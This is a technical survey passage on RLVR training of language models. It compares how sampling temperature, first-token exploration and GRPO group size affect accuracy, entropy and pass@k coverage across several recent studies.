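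The error matters even when all three tokens are equally good. Take the rollouts that share an advantage A, and let η be the learning rate. The expected change in a token's logit is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v]=\eta A\,\big[\pi_T(v)-\pi(v)\big]$$

At T = 1.5, the bracket is −0.11 for the most likely token, +0.08 for the second and +0.03 for the least likely. Successful rollouts (A > 0) therefore flatten the policy and failed rollouts (A < 0) sharpen it, even though there was no reason to change any token's probability. If the update also uses the sampling temperature, the two terms in the bracket are equal and the drift disappears.

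*Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares updating at the sampling temperatures with updating at one fixed temperature, using a method that gives different tokens different temperatures. Updating at the sampling temperatures worked better and made training more stable, particularly early on, when the gradients were large. The drawback is that this improves the model's behavior at the training temperature, while users may run it at another. Importance weights, which correct for how often the sampler drew each token, are an alternative.

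### Comparing fixed temperatures

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, trained an early version of their 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics at T = 1.0 and at T = 0.6. Both runs used 64 prompts per batch, 16 rollouts per prompt and a limit of about 16,000 tokens. The researchers tested both models on AIME 2025 at T = 0.6, so only the training temperature differed. The model trained at 1.0 scored higher in the end, while the other stagnated. The report gives conflicting accounts of the early phase. Its summary says that the higher temperature gave lower accuracy at first, but its description of the experiment says that the model learned more slowly at the lower temperature.

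He and colleagues suspect that when a group's answers are too similar, the update concentrates on the few tokens those answers share. They found that temperature had a large effect on entropy at the start of training, while larger batches and groups had little effect. Their experiment does not isolate temperature, because an extra loss term pushed entropy back up in both runs whenever it fell below 0.2. The term's strength adjusted automatically, so it may have raised entropy more in the lower-temperature run.

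Programming gave a similar result. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on competitive programming problems at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. A program earned a reward of 1 only if it passed every test. Higher temperatures gave better accuracy, though entropy was steadier at lower ones. According to the paper, a high temperature can cause an "entropy explosion", in which the policy becomes more and more random. The main run used T = 1.0, top-p of 0.95, a batch size of 128 and eight rollouts per problem. The limit on answer length was between 44,000 and 48,000 tokens. In answers that long, top-p sampling probably prevents many errors that would ruin the answer, because it removes the least likely tokens.

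Both teams published curves but no final scores for their comparisons. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives numbers for two small Qwen3 base models trained with GRPO on the MATH dataset. Accuracy is averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, and pass@8 over three of them.

| Training temperature | 1.7B model, accuracy | 1.7B model, pass@8 | 4B model, accuracy | 4B model, pass@8 |
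|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27.7% | 57.7% | 37.6% | 68.0% |
| 1.0 | 28.9% | 56.1% | 38.5% | 68.4% |
| 1.2 | 29.4% | 59.6% | 39.6% | 68.2% |

Doubling the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 raised accuracy by about two points in both models. Training itself raised accuracy far more, from 13.2% and 22.4% in the untrained models. Coverage, which exploration should improve most, showed no clear trend with temperature in the larger model.

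### Setting the temperature by measured diversity

The same temperature can produce very different amounts of exploration in different models. An and colleagues sampled answers from several models at a range of temperatures and measured diversity as the share of four-word sequences that were distinct. At the same temperature, Qwen3 models gave less diverse answers than models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its answers).

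For Qwen3-4B, accuracy on AIME 2024 was stable between T = 0.6 and T = 1.4. It fell slightly between 1.4 and 1.55, where the answers were more diverse, and collapsed between 1.55 and 1.7 as noisy tokens appeared. *POLARIS* starts training at the temperature where accuracy begins to fall, which was 1.4 for Qwen3-4B but only 0.7 for a 7-billion-parameter distilled model. In the *POLARIS* comparison, starting at the common settings of 0.6 or 1.0 gave worse results. Teams still disagree about the right starting value, and the Skywork team used T = 1.0 for a model of the same size from the same distilled family.

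Reinforcement learning makes successful patterns more likely, so sampling at a fixed temperature produces less variety as training goes on. After each stage, An and colleagues tried several higher temperatures and picked one that restored the earlier diversity score. They raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and then 1.1 for the distilled model, and from 1.4 to 1.45 and then 1.5 for Qwen3-4B. Raising the temperature worked better than keeping it constant and led to longer answers.

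Liao, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Efficiency and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, automated the adjustment. At training step s, they compare the current entropy H_s with the entropy of the first batch, H_0, and set

$$T_{s+1}=T_s\left(1+\frac{T_s\,\ln(H_0/H_s)}{\ln|V|+\ln\ln|V|}\right)$$

where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If entropy has halved at T = 1 and the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, the formula raises the temperature to about 1.05. The correction is so small because the formula assumes a distribution with one dominant token and a very long tail, whose entropy reacts strongly to temperature. Toward the end of training, the target entropy falls by 10% so that the model can settle.

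Compared with ordinary GRPO, this method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 60.4% to 62.0% and its pass@16 from 85.6% to 87.6%, averaged over three runs and four benchmarks. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 1.3 points on pass@1 and 2.4 on pass@16. The method also moved rollouts from easy problems to hard ones, so temperature accounts for only part of these gains.

The exact schedule seems to matter, though the differences may just be noise. When Zhuang and colleagues raised the temperature by 0.1 every 50 updates, the model did about as well as with a linear rise. Raising it by 0.05 every 25 updates hurt accuracy, although the average rate of increase was the same. They suggest the model needs time to settle after each increase.

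### Varying the temperature within an answer or a group

A single temperature treats every token alike, yet randomness is useful when choosing a method and harmful when adding two numbers. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Let It Calm*, propose starting each answer hot and cooling it as it goes. Token t gets the temperature

$$T_t=\max\big(1+T_{\max}-e^{t/d},\;T_{\min}\big)$$

where d controls the speed of cooling. They call the method exploratory annealed decoding. For their smaller models, which have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, T_max was 1.2, T_min was 0.1 and d started at 25. By the formula, the temperature then falls below 1.0 within five tokens and reaches its minimum after about nineteen. Because d grows by 5 with every update, the cooling takes about 390 tokens after 100 updates. A 7-billion-parameter model needed a minimum of 0.8, since very low temperatures led it to write plausible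 but wrong solutions.

The case for starting an answer at a high temperature rests partly on an experiment by Yang and colleagues with a distilled Llama model. Majority voting gave better results when they branched new continuations from an early point in an answer than from a late one. In training, annealing the temperature gave a higher pass@16 than fixing it at 0.6, 1.0 or 1.2, though the advantage narrowed with 16 rollouts per prompt. Truncated importance weights, which cap the correction for off-policy sampling, helped keep later training stable.

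Another option is to mix temperatures within a group. Zhuang and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned well at fixed temperatures only up to about 1.4. A mixture of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 kept pace with the fastest single temperature and overtook it after 95 updates. A mixture of 1.0 with four temperatures from 1.8 to 2.1 matched training at 1.0 alone. When the four higher temperatures were around 3, the final score was 0.51 instead of 0.56. A few sensible rollouts are apparently enough for the model to learn, even when the rest are close to gibberish. Mixing therefore limits the harm from a bad choice of temperature, which is useful because the best temperature may change during a run.

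The same researchers also varied the temperature by token, using a higher value where the model was uncertain. Average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 18.0% with a fixed temperature of 1.0 to 23.5%. But pass@256 on AIME 2025 fell from 51.7% to 40.5%, below the untrained model's 44.4%. More randomness during training evidently does not guarantee a wider range of solutions afterwards.

Zhou and colleagues let the model learn its own temperature. Before each token, a small added network uses the model's internal state to either keep the current temperature or set a new one. The rewards that train the language model also train this network. The update reuses the stored temperature at which each token was sampled, which avoids a mismatch between sampling and training. The network learned, without instruction, to set high temperatures for uncertain reasoning and low ones for arithmetic and final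 answers. Zhou and colleagues compared this method with annealing on the same two Qwen3 models.

| Training temperature | 1.7B model, accuracy | 1.7B model, pass@8 | 4B model, accuracy | 4B model, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1.2 | 29.4% | 59.6% | 39.6% | 68.2% |
| Annealed from 1.2 to 0.1 | 29.4% | 59.7% | 39.7% | 68.8% |
| Learned | 30.5% | 61.8% | 40.9% | 73.5% |

Annealing performed almost the same as a fixed temperature of 1.2, so its advantage in the original study may depend on the models and settings. The learned temperature raised accuracy by about one point. It raised the 4B model's pass@8 by more, but most of that gain comes from solving three more problems on AIME 2024 and two more on AMC 2023, both small competition tests.

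### Randomizing only the first token

Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, concentrate all the extra randomness on the first token of the answer, usually a word like "First", "Let" or "To". In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most likely first token had an average probability of 65% on GSM8K, while the twentieth most likely had about one in 77,000. Yet the model's accuracy was 87.7% when the researchers forced it to begin with the most likely token, and still 85.4% when they forced it to begin with the twentieth.

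Raising the temperature is a poor way to reach such openings. At T = 2.0, the twentieth-ranked token still has a probability of only about 0.18%, so a group of eight rollouts contains it 1.4% of the time. If T = 2.0 applies to the whole answer, every later step also becomes more error-prone. Kim and No's method, REFT, instead picks four first tokens at random from the model's top 20, gives each an equal share of the rollouts, and samples the rest of the answer normally.

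They compared it with other ways of diversifying rollouts, including two from Zhuang and colleagues, by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K. Every run used GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt, and only the sampling differed.

| Sampling method | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 84.53% | 95.38% | 98.64% |
| Temperatures from 1.0 to 1.4 in each group | 85.06% | 95.45% | 98.33% |
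| T = 1.2 for the 40% most uncertain tokens | 85.67% | 95.68% | 97.95% |
| Branching at uncertain points (LATR) | 84.61% | 96.06% | 97.73% |
| T = 2.0 for the first token only | 85.59% | 95.83% | 98.56% |
| Four first tokens from the top 20 (REFT) | 86.28% | 96.13% | 99.39% |

The three earlier methods improved pass@1 and pass@8 but fell below ordinary GRPO on pass@64. Only REFT improved all three metrics, and it added almost nothing to sampling time, whereas the earlier methods took 1.34 to 4.81 times as long. The differences are small, partly because GSM8K is nearly solved at 64 attempts. REFT's gain on pass@64 is about ten of the 1,319 test problems.

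On harder mathematics, REFT raised the average pass@1 of the 7-billion-parameter model from 37.6% to 43.8%. But three of the four tests have only 30 or 40 problems, and most of the increase comes from eight more correct answers on those three.

The benefit seems to come from what follows the opening. When Kim and No kept ordinary sampling but excluded the first token from the update, the results hardly changed. Applying the REFT procedure to the second token, or to the most uncertain of the first 64 tokens, helped less than applying it to the first. Kim and No omitted importance weights because weights based on the original probabilities would almost cancel the contribution of the rare openings.

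### Temperature and entropy collapse

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE-RL*, found that raising the sampling temperature doesn't keep the policy itself varied, even if it gives more varied rollouts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary GRPO and varied the temperature of all the rollouts together. Entropy kept falling at both high and low temperatures, at only slightly different rates.

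The effect of sampling temperature on entropy depended on whether the added rollouts were successes or failures. The experiments used batches of 512 prompts with eight rollouts each and mixed in 64 extra rollouts sampled at a higher (hot) or lower (cold) temperature. Adding only hot successes raised entropy while rewards stayed competitive. Adding only hot failures made entropy fall even faster than in ordinary GRPO. Cold successes lowered entropy and cold failures raised it, but training on cold failures also made rewards collapse.

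The three-token example suggests why. Wang and colleagues sample the extra rollouts at a temperature above 1 but calculate the update at T = 1. This mismatch pulls the policy toward the flatter sampling distribution after a success and pushes it away after a failure. In GRPO the advantages of a group sum to zero, so the two effects largely cancel in a group with both successes and failures. Their theorem covers only the effect of successes. It shows that, in a simplified model with small updates and independent logits, sampling slightly above T = 1 slows any entropy decline caused by training on successes.

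They turned the finding into a method that adds a small number of successful rollouts, less than 2% of all samples. The sampling temperature for these is 1 plus the gap between a target entropy and the current one, limited to between 0.8 and 1.2. This keeps entropy close to the target. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 51.6% with ordinary GRPO to 54.8%, and two other models gained about two points each. Adding an entropy bonus to the loss gave at most 51.7% on the first model. The method also changes the loss, since the selected successes have their own objective.

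These results show a limit to what temperature can do, but they don't contradict the earlier comparisons. At T = 1.0, He and colleagues also saw entropy eventually fall, yet the model still learned more than at 0.6. A higher temperature can produce additional useful rollouts before the policy narrows. Raising it during training, as in *POLARIS*, can keep the rollouts varied for longer, although the policy itself continues to narrow.

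### Different words and different strategies

Two rollouts can share almost no wording and still solve a problem the same way. The four-word measure in *POLARIS* would count them as diverse, but comparing them provides little information about which strategy is better. Temperature acts on one token at a time, and each rollout is sampled independently, so nothing steers a group toward different strategies.

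*The Road Less Traveled* (Kang and Zhang, 2025) shows how quickly independent samples start to repeat. Kang and Zhang asked DeepSeek-V3.1 for names of places in China in a fixed format, always at T = 1. In 500 separate requests for one place, it gave only 11 different answers. They also asked for several different places at a time, so that each answer was conditioned on the earlier ones in its list. Lists of five gave 22 different places, and lists of ten gave 80 among 500 answers.

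The effect was larger in training. Kang and Zhang chose 20 places as hidden targets and rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for naming any of them. With 16 independent rollouts per update, the model found one target and then repeated it, so its coverage stayed at 5%. When it wrote its 16 guesses one after another, coverage rose to 77%. Switching to sequential guesses also restored variety in a model that had already collapsed onto a single answer. A higher temperature might have produced a few more places in the independent runs, but they did not test one. The task also favours their method, because it requires little more than naming places the model hasn't already listed.

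Full solutions are too long to write one after another, so for harder problems the model first lists short plans, each different from the previous ones, and then expands each plan into a separate solution. For tasks that involve a series of moves, it proposes several different actions at each step. On three such tasks, this approach had a higher success rate than RAGEN, an existing method for training agents. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the success rate was 34%, compared with 16% for RAGEN and 15% for RAGEN with an entropy bonus. The margins were smaller in the number game Countdown (57% against 50% and 53%) and the grid game FrozenLake (26% against 21% for both baselines). A wrong push in Sokoban often can't be undone, so a different plan is more useful there than a reworded version of the first.

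## Group size

Raising the temperature makes every rollout more random. A larger group also brings more unlikely answers into training, but leaves the probability of each answer unchanged. Compute grows in proportion to the group size G. Researchers have tried sizes from 2 to 2,048, and their recommendations range from two rollouts to hundreds.

### Three effects of more rollouts

A larger group is more likely to be mixed. On problems of medium difficulty, groups larger than eight add little to this benefit, because nearly all groups of eight are already mixed. But training sets also contain many problems that are much easier or much harder. Bay and Yearick used measured success rates for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, and found that 44% of groups of eight would have zero variance. They also showed that the size of GRPO's update for a prompt is proportional to the standard deviation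 of the group's rewards. At a success rate of 50%, a group of eight gives on average 93% of the update that a very large group would give, but at 5% it gives only 54%. Reaching 95% of that update takes 11 rollouts at a success rate of 50% and 69 at 5%, which is an argument for giving hard prompts more rollouts than easy ones.

Second, larger groups are more likely to include rare successes. A solution with a probability of 2% appears in 15% of groups of eight and in 73% of groups of 64. This matters even on problems that the model often solves, since a group can contain both correct and incorrect answers without including the rare solution.

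Third, a larger group makes the baseline less noisy. The baseline is the group's average reward, which estimates the success rate p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/G). At p = 50%, the standard error is about 18 percentage points with eight rollouts and 6 with 64.

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a more precise baseline from the other effects of a larger group. One run used 256 rollouts per problem and another used 64. A third run generated 256 rollouts and calculated the advantages from all of them, but updated the model on a random 64. The third run did about as well as the run with 64, and the run with 256 did best, so the more precise baseline helped very little. Cheng and colleagues attribute the better result with the full 256 to broader exploration. But that run also averaged each update over four times as many answers, which reduces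 noise even if the extra answers contain nothing new.

### Mixed groups that miss a rare solution

Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability p, and that one rare correct solution has probability τ. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated the chance that a group is mixed, and therefore changes the model, but does not contain this solution:

$$P(\text{mixed, rare solution missed})=(1-\tau)^G-(p-\tau)^G-(1-p)^G$$

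The first term is the chance that no rollout uses the rare solution. The second term removes the groups in which every rollout succeeds in some other way, and the third removes the groups in which every rollout fails. With p = 0.5 and τ = 0.02, the results are:

| Group size (G) | Zero variance | Mixed, rare solution missed | Mixed, rare solution included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
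| 8 | 0.008 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| 32 | almost 0 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 256 | almost 0 | 0.006 | 0.994 |

The risk of updating the model without sampling the rare solution is greatest at intermediate group sizes, such as the eight rollouts that many projects use. Half of all groups of two leave the model unchanged, and groups of 256 almost always include the rare solution.

These probabilities are per group, so they compare runs with the same number of groups. With a fixed number of rollouts, larger groups mean fewer groups, which can reverse the comparison. Splitting 256 rollouts into 128 pairs gives about 61 groups that are mixed and miss the rare solution, while splitting them into 32 groups of eight gives about 27.

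A correct solution missing from the group can lose probability because all the probabilities must sum to 1. Suppose a common correct solution has a probability of 48%, a rare correct one 2%, one wrong answer 10%, and all other wrong answers 40%. A group contains only the common solution and the first wrong answer, and the update raises the common solution's logit by 0.5 and lowers the wrong answer's by 0.5. The common solution rises to about 62%, and the total probability of a correct answer rises from 50% to 64%. But the rare solution falls to 1.6%, which makes it harder to sample.

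There is also a more direct loss in the simplified model that Plyusov and colleagues analyse, where each answer i is a single choice with its own logit z_i and probability π_i. One update changes the logit by

$$\Delta z_i=\frac{\eta}{G}\,\pi_i\,(R_i-S),\qquad S=R_cP_c+R_wP_w$$

Here η is the learning rate, and R_i is the answer's reward if the group contains it and 0 if not. R_c and R_w are the rewards for correct and wrong answers, and P_c and P_w are the total probabilities of the correct and wrong answers in the group. When S is positive, as it tends to be on problems the model usually solves, the logit of every unsampled answer falls. The rare solution can also gain probability if the group contains a very likely wrong answer, because the update redistributes that answer's probability. In a real language model, solutions share tokens and weights, so reinforcing one may make another more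 or less likely in ways this simplified model leaves out.

The framework comes from *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which used it to study the total probability of all correct answers. *BroRL* proved that sampled answers always increase this total, while unsampled answers can increase or decrease it. The average influence of an unsampled answer with probability π is proportional to π²(1 − π)^G, which shrinks as the group size G grows. Plyusov and colleagues accept this result but point out that the total can rise while unsampled correct answers lose probability.

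A further simulation had 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The correct answers together began with 63% of the probability, but nearly all had only about 0.006% each. Over 1,000 updates, the total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size from 2 to 131,072. Small groups learned slowly and preserved most of the correct answers' original probability. At intermediate sizes, the policy concentrated on a few correct answers and the rest lost almost all their probability. Only groups of 131,072 preserved practically all of the correct answers' original probability. The boundaries between these ranges depend on the starting probabilities, so they don't show which group sizes would cause such losses in a language model.

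Liu, Lu and colleagues had run almost the same simulation at a tenth of the learning rate and concluded, more favourably, that larger groups steadily reduce the losses. Plyusov and colleagues found that at this lower rate the policy was still unrealistically spread out after 1,000 updates. When they continued for 50,000 updates, the same concentration appeared.

### Accuracy and coverage from 2 to 32 rollouts

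Plyusov and colleagues tested whether language models follow this pattern by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 39,000 maths problems at five group sizes. Each run could make up to ten passes through the data, so larger groups also used more compute. The table gives averages over six maths benchmarks and over three others covering instruction following, logic puzzles and science questions.

| Group size | Maths pass@1 | Maths pass@256 | Other subjects pass@256 |
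|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.9% | 70.5% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 67.3% |
| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% | 59.7% |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 55.9% |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 61.7% |

Accuracy rose with group size, while coverage fell and then partly recovered. The dip also appears on the larger benchmarks, so it isn't due to a handful of competition problems. On MATH-500, pass@256 was 96.7% with groups of two, 92.8% with groups of eight and 94.3% with groups of 32. Training with groups of two raised maths accuracy by 25 points over the untrained model, compared with 28 for groups of 32, and used a sixteenth of the rollouts per prompt.

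Plyusov and colleagues suggest that pairs preserve coverage because many of them produce no update. To check this, they collected 1,263 correct answers to which the untrained model assigned very low probability and measured how much training lowered that probability. The average log-probability per token fell by 0.19 with pairs, 0.68 with groups of eight and 0.52 with groups of 32, which matches the order of the pass@256 scores.

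The formula can't be the whole explanation, though. Losing one of several solutions to a problem doesn't by itself lower pass@k on that problem, because pass@k depends only on the total probability of a correct answer. For coverage to fall, the model must also lose methods it needs on other problems.

Coverage can fall even when each problem has only one accepted solution. Plyusov and colleagues trained a small model on mazes, accepting only one path through each. With ordinary GRPO, pass@k on new mazes often dropped early in training and recovered later. The final pass@256 rose from 67.3% with groups of four to 76.9% with groups of 128, without the deep dip at middle group sizes seen in the language model.

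Their remedy, F-GRPO, keeps the group size and gives less weight to groups that mostly succeed. If k of the G rollouts are correct, it multiplies the group's advantages by

$$\left(1-\frac{k}{G}\right)^{\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.5, a group with seven successes out of eight gets a weight of 0.35, and one with a single success gets 0.94. In the same Qwen2.5-7B experiment with groups of eight, this weighting raised maths pass@1 from 37.3% to 38.6% and pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3%, which is about the coverage ordinary GRPO reaches with 32 rollouts. Maths pass@256 improved for all nine combinations of three models and three training methods, by 3.9 points on average.

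Some of this gain comes from smaller updates. Ordinary GRPO with the learning rate lowered to match reached 69.2% pass@256 in maths, recovering five of the six points. The lower rate recovered much less in other subjects, where pass@256 was 57.9%, compared with 63.3% for F-GRPO. At the same group size, a KL penalty and differential smoothing, which modifies the rewards, gave better maths coverage than F-GRPO (72.0% and 73.8%) but lower maths accuracy.

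### The best size for a given budget

The sweep by Plyusov and colleagues gave larger groups more compute. Cheng and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed number of rollouts, C, among problems per batch (B), rollouts per problem (G) and updates (M):

$$C=B\times G\times M$$

The experiments used about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours and tested group sizes from 8 to 2,048. Most runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either an easy or a hard set of maths problems. Before this training, the model succeeded in 30% to 60% of attempts on the easy set and in at most one of 16 attempts on the hard set. The main measure was average accuracy on new problems of the same difficulty.

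Training with small groups improved quickly and then plateaued, while training with large groups improved more slowly but for longer, so the best group size rose with the budget before levelling off. With 32 problems per batch, it levelled off at 512 on the easy set, and groups of 2,048 did no better. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, it levelled off at 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting.

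Group size (G) affected accuracy more than the number of problems per batch (B). On the easy set, varying G changed accuracy by 9.2%, while varying B changed it by 1.9%. On the hard set, the changes were 3.1% and 2.2%. Larger groups overtook groups of eight at high budgets on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, though the best size differed between models.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) supports the finding that the best group size depends on the compute budget, though over a narrower range, comparing groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 on 7-billion-parameter models. Models trained with groups of 32 learned most from a given number of problems, but smaller groups worked better when compute was scarce. Small changes in G may make no visible difference. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), GRPO with 8, 12 and 16 rollouts reached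 final scores of 15.6%, 15.3% and 15.4% on a programming benchmark.

Cheng and colleagues needed different training recipes for easy and hard problems. In an ablation with groups of 16, they switched two common loss terms on and off, a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading out its probabilities. On easy problems, using both gave the highest reward, because entropy collapsed early without enough regularization. On hard problems, the same terms made entropy and answer length explode. Excluding zero-variance groups from these terms reduced the instability but did not eliminate it, and removing both terms gave the best result.

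The main experiments therefore used both terms on the easy set and neither on the hard set, which makes the two sets harder to compare. Cheng and colleagues report that the scaling pattern doesn't depend on this choice as long as training is stable. All the main runs sampled at T = 0.6. Sampling at T = 1 produces rare tokens more often, so the best group size could be different at that temperature.

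### Different gains on easy and hard problems

Cheng and colleagues tested what larger groups improved by giving the trained models four attempts per problem. They measured coverage as how often at least one attempt succeeded (best@4, the same as pass@4) and reliability as how often all four did (worst@4).

On easy problems, reliability (worst@4) needed larger groups than coverage (best@4) did. The model could already find a correct answer, and the extra rollouts helped it do so consistently. On hard problems, larger groups improved coverage by finding rare successes, but reliability peaked at a smaller group size. This trade-off was sharpest on problems that the untrained model had failed in all 128 attempts, where larger groups kept improving best@4 at high budgets but worst@4 was highest at G = 64.

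On the hard set, groups of 512 reached a lower final accuracy than smaller groups did. Cheng and colleagues explain that very large groups use much of the budget on problems the model still fails to solve, which leaves fewer updates for problems it sometimes solves.

Increasing the group size from 64 to 512 helps mainly within a narrow range of success rates. For a problem with a success rate of one in 500, it raises the chance that a group contains a success from 12% to 64%. At a success rate of 3%, a group of 64 already contains a success 86% of the time, and at one in 100,000, even a group of 512 does so only 0.5% of the time. Larger groups also mean fewer updates for the same number of rollouts. With 32 problems per batch, a million rollouts allow about 490 updates with groups of 64 but only 61 with groups of 512.

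This is consistent with Bay and Yearick's finding that hard prompts need larger groups. Their figures are for the number of rollouts needed to bring one update close to its large-group value, and don't account for the updates those rollouts could have been used for elsewhere.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the mix of difficulties, comparing groups of 8 and 64 on 5,000 training problems. The larger groups did better at high budgets whether the training set contained only hard problems, equal parts hard and easy, or half hard with a quarter each of easy and very easy. The exception was very easy test problems, where accuracy had little room to improve. After training only on hard problems, the model could no longer solve many easier ones. Replacing half of the hard problems with easy ones largely prevented this but slightly lowered accuracy on hard problems. Adding very easy problems didn't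 help further and sometimes made results worse.

### Interference between problems

If there were only one training problem, many small updates should be better than a few large ones. For a simplified policy with a separate logit for each answer, Cheng and colleagues give a bound on the remaining error after M updates that is proportional to

$$\frac{a}{G\,M}+\frac{b}{M}$$

where a and b are constants, with b much smaller than a. The first term depends only on the total number of rollouts, so it doesn't matter how they are divided. The second falls only with more updates.

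Cheng and colleagues nevertheless found that larger groups performed better at high compute budgets. They attribute this to interference, where an update that helps on one problem can hurt performance on another. Some problems in the easy set, which the model had solved 30% to 60% of the time before training, ended with a success rate near zero. At equal compute, groups of eight left the model very good at some problems and unable to solve others. Groups of 128 gave more even results and left fewer hard problems unsolved.

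Interference is a plausible explanation, but this comparison doesn't isolate it. At equal compute, the runs with groups of eight made 16 times as many updates, and a policy that changes more often has more chances to specialize, whatever the group size.

### Continuing a stalled run with 512 rollouts

*BroRL* tests large groups late in training. Liu, Lu and colleagues started from the second version of the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model, which had stopped improving after 3,000 updates. They continued training it with either the original 16 rollouts per prompt or 512. The last row of the table comes from a longer run, which NVIDIA describes in *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*.

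| Further training | Rollouts generated | Hours | Maths | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| G = 16, 535 updates | 10.4 million | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| G = 512, 107 updates | 11.2 million | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| G = 512, 191 updates | 20.0 million | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |
| G = 512, 419 updates | – | 393.9 | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

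With a similar number of rollouts, the larger groups scored between 0.6 and 1.3 points higher. They also took less time, because generating many answers to the same prompt uses the hardware more efficiently. In a comparison of more than 10,000 individual results at equal training time, the advantage in pass@1 was small, at 0.33 percentage points, but very unlikely to be due to chance. Some benchmarks did not improve with either method.

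Part of the gain probably comes from having more mixed groups. Both runs discarded zero-variance groups, which left 41% of the rollouts at G = 16 and 62% at G = 512. The runs in the second and third rows therefore learned from about 4.3 and 7.0 million rollouts. The run with larger groups also used fewer prompts per update and a higher learning rate. Liu, Lu and colleagues tried no sizes between 16 and 512, so groups of 64 might have achieved much of the same improvement.

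### Training with pairs

At the other extreme, *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used only two rollouts per prompt. Across several models and tasks, training with pairs achieved 98.1% of the performance of training with groups of 16, using an eighth of the rollouts and 21% of the training time.

They argue that when a group contains both correct and wrong answers, GRPO moves the model toward the average correct answer and away from the average wrong one. More rollouts make the estimates of those two averages more precise, but one correct answer and one wrong one are enough for an unbiased estimate of the difference between the averages.

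A pair may seem far too small to estimate the success rate, but the errors average out over many pairs. If the two results differ, the correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong one −1. If they agree, both get 0. A correct answer's partner fails with probability 1 − p, so its average advantage is 1 − p. In a very large group it would be

$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The two expressions differ by a factor that depends on difficulty. A success on a problem with p = 10% has an average advantage of 0.9 in pairs and 3.0 in large groups. At p = 50%, the averages are 0.5 and 1.0. A success on the harder problem therefore has three times the weight of one on the easier problem in large groups, but only 1.8 times the weight in pairs. Pairs also seldom include a rare success. Neither disadvantage matters much when the training problems are of medium difficulty.

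### More rollouts and training collapse

A larger group doesn't necessarily stabilize an unstable run. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) studied LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. The rank of these matrices limits how complex the change to the model can be. On a set of very hard maths problems, Qwen3 8B reached 73.1% at rank 64 but only 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. At the two higher ranks training itself collapsed, which is different from a collapse in the variety of answers.

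| Training method | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 75.0% | 78.1% | 78.7% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| All weights | 78.1% | 77.3% | 79.1% |
| QuanTA, another type of adapter | 75.0% | 84.0% | 78.5% |

At rank 256, quadrupling the group size left accuracy close to zero. The differences in the other rows may be noise, since accuracy across repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 8 points with all weights and 10 points with QuanTA. Doubling the batch size at rank 64 reduced accuracy from 73.1% to 8.7%, partly because a single pass through the data then contained half as many updates. Kazakov and Javat suspect that the adapter's structure determines which runs are stable. Groups of hundreds of rollouts have not been tested in this setting.

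### Where the findings conflict

The results for 2 and 512 rollouts are compatible because the two studies tested different conditions. Wu, Ma and colleagues measured how much performance remained when pairs used far less compute. Liu, Lu and colleagues started from a model that had already received 3,000 updates and no longer benefited from small groups. Cheng and colleagues also found that larger groups become the better choice as the budget grows. The key-and-hammer puzzle, where small groups did better with a fixed number of attempts, fits the low-budget end of this pattern.

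Findings on coverage conflict. The argument in *BroRL* implies that larger groups should improve pass@k. In a sweep by Plyusov and colleagues, however, groups of two had the highest pass@256, and groups of eight did worse than both smaller and larger ones. Cheng and colleagues found that larger groups improved coverage on hard problems, but they measured it with four attempts, which would usually miss a solution that appears once in a hundred. In the sweep by Plyusov and colleagues, coverage was rising again at 32 rollouts, the largest size tested, so groups of several hundred might still overtake pairs.

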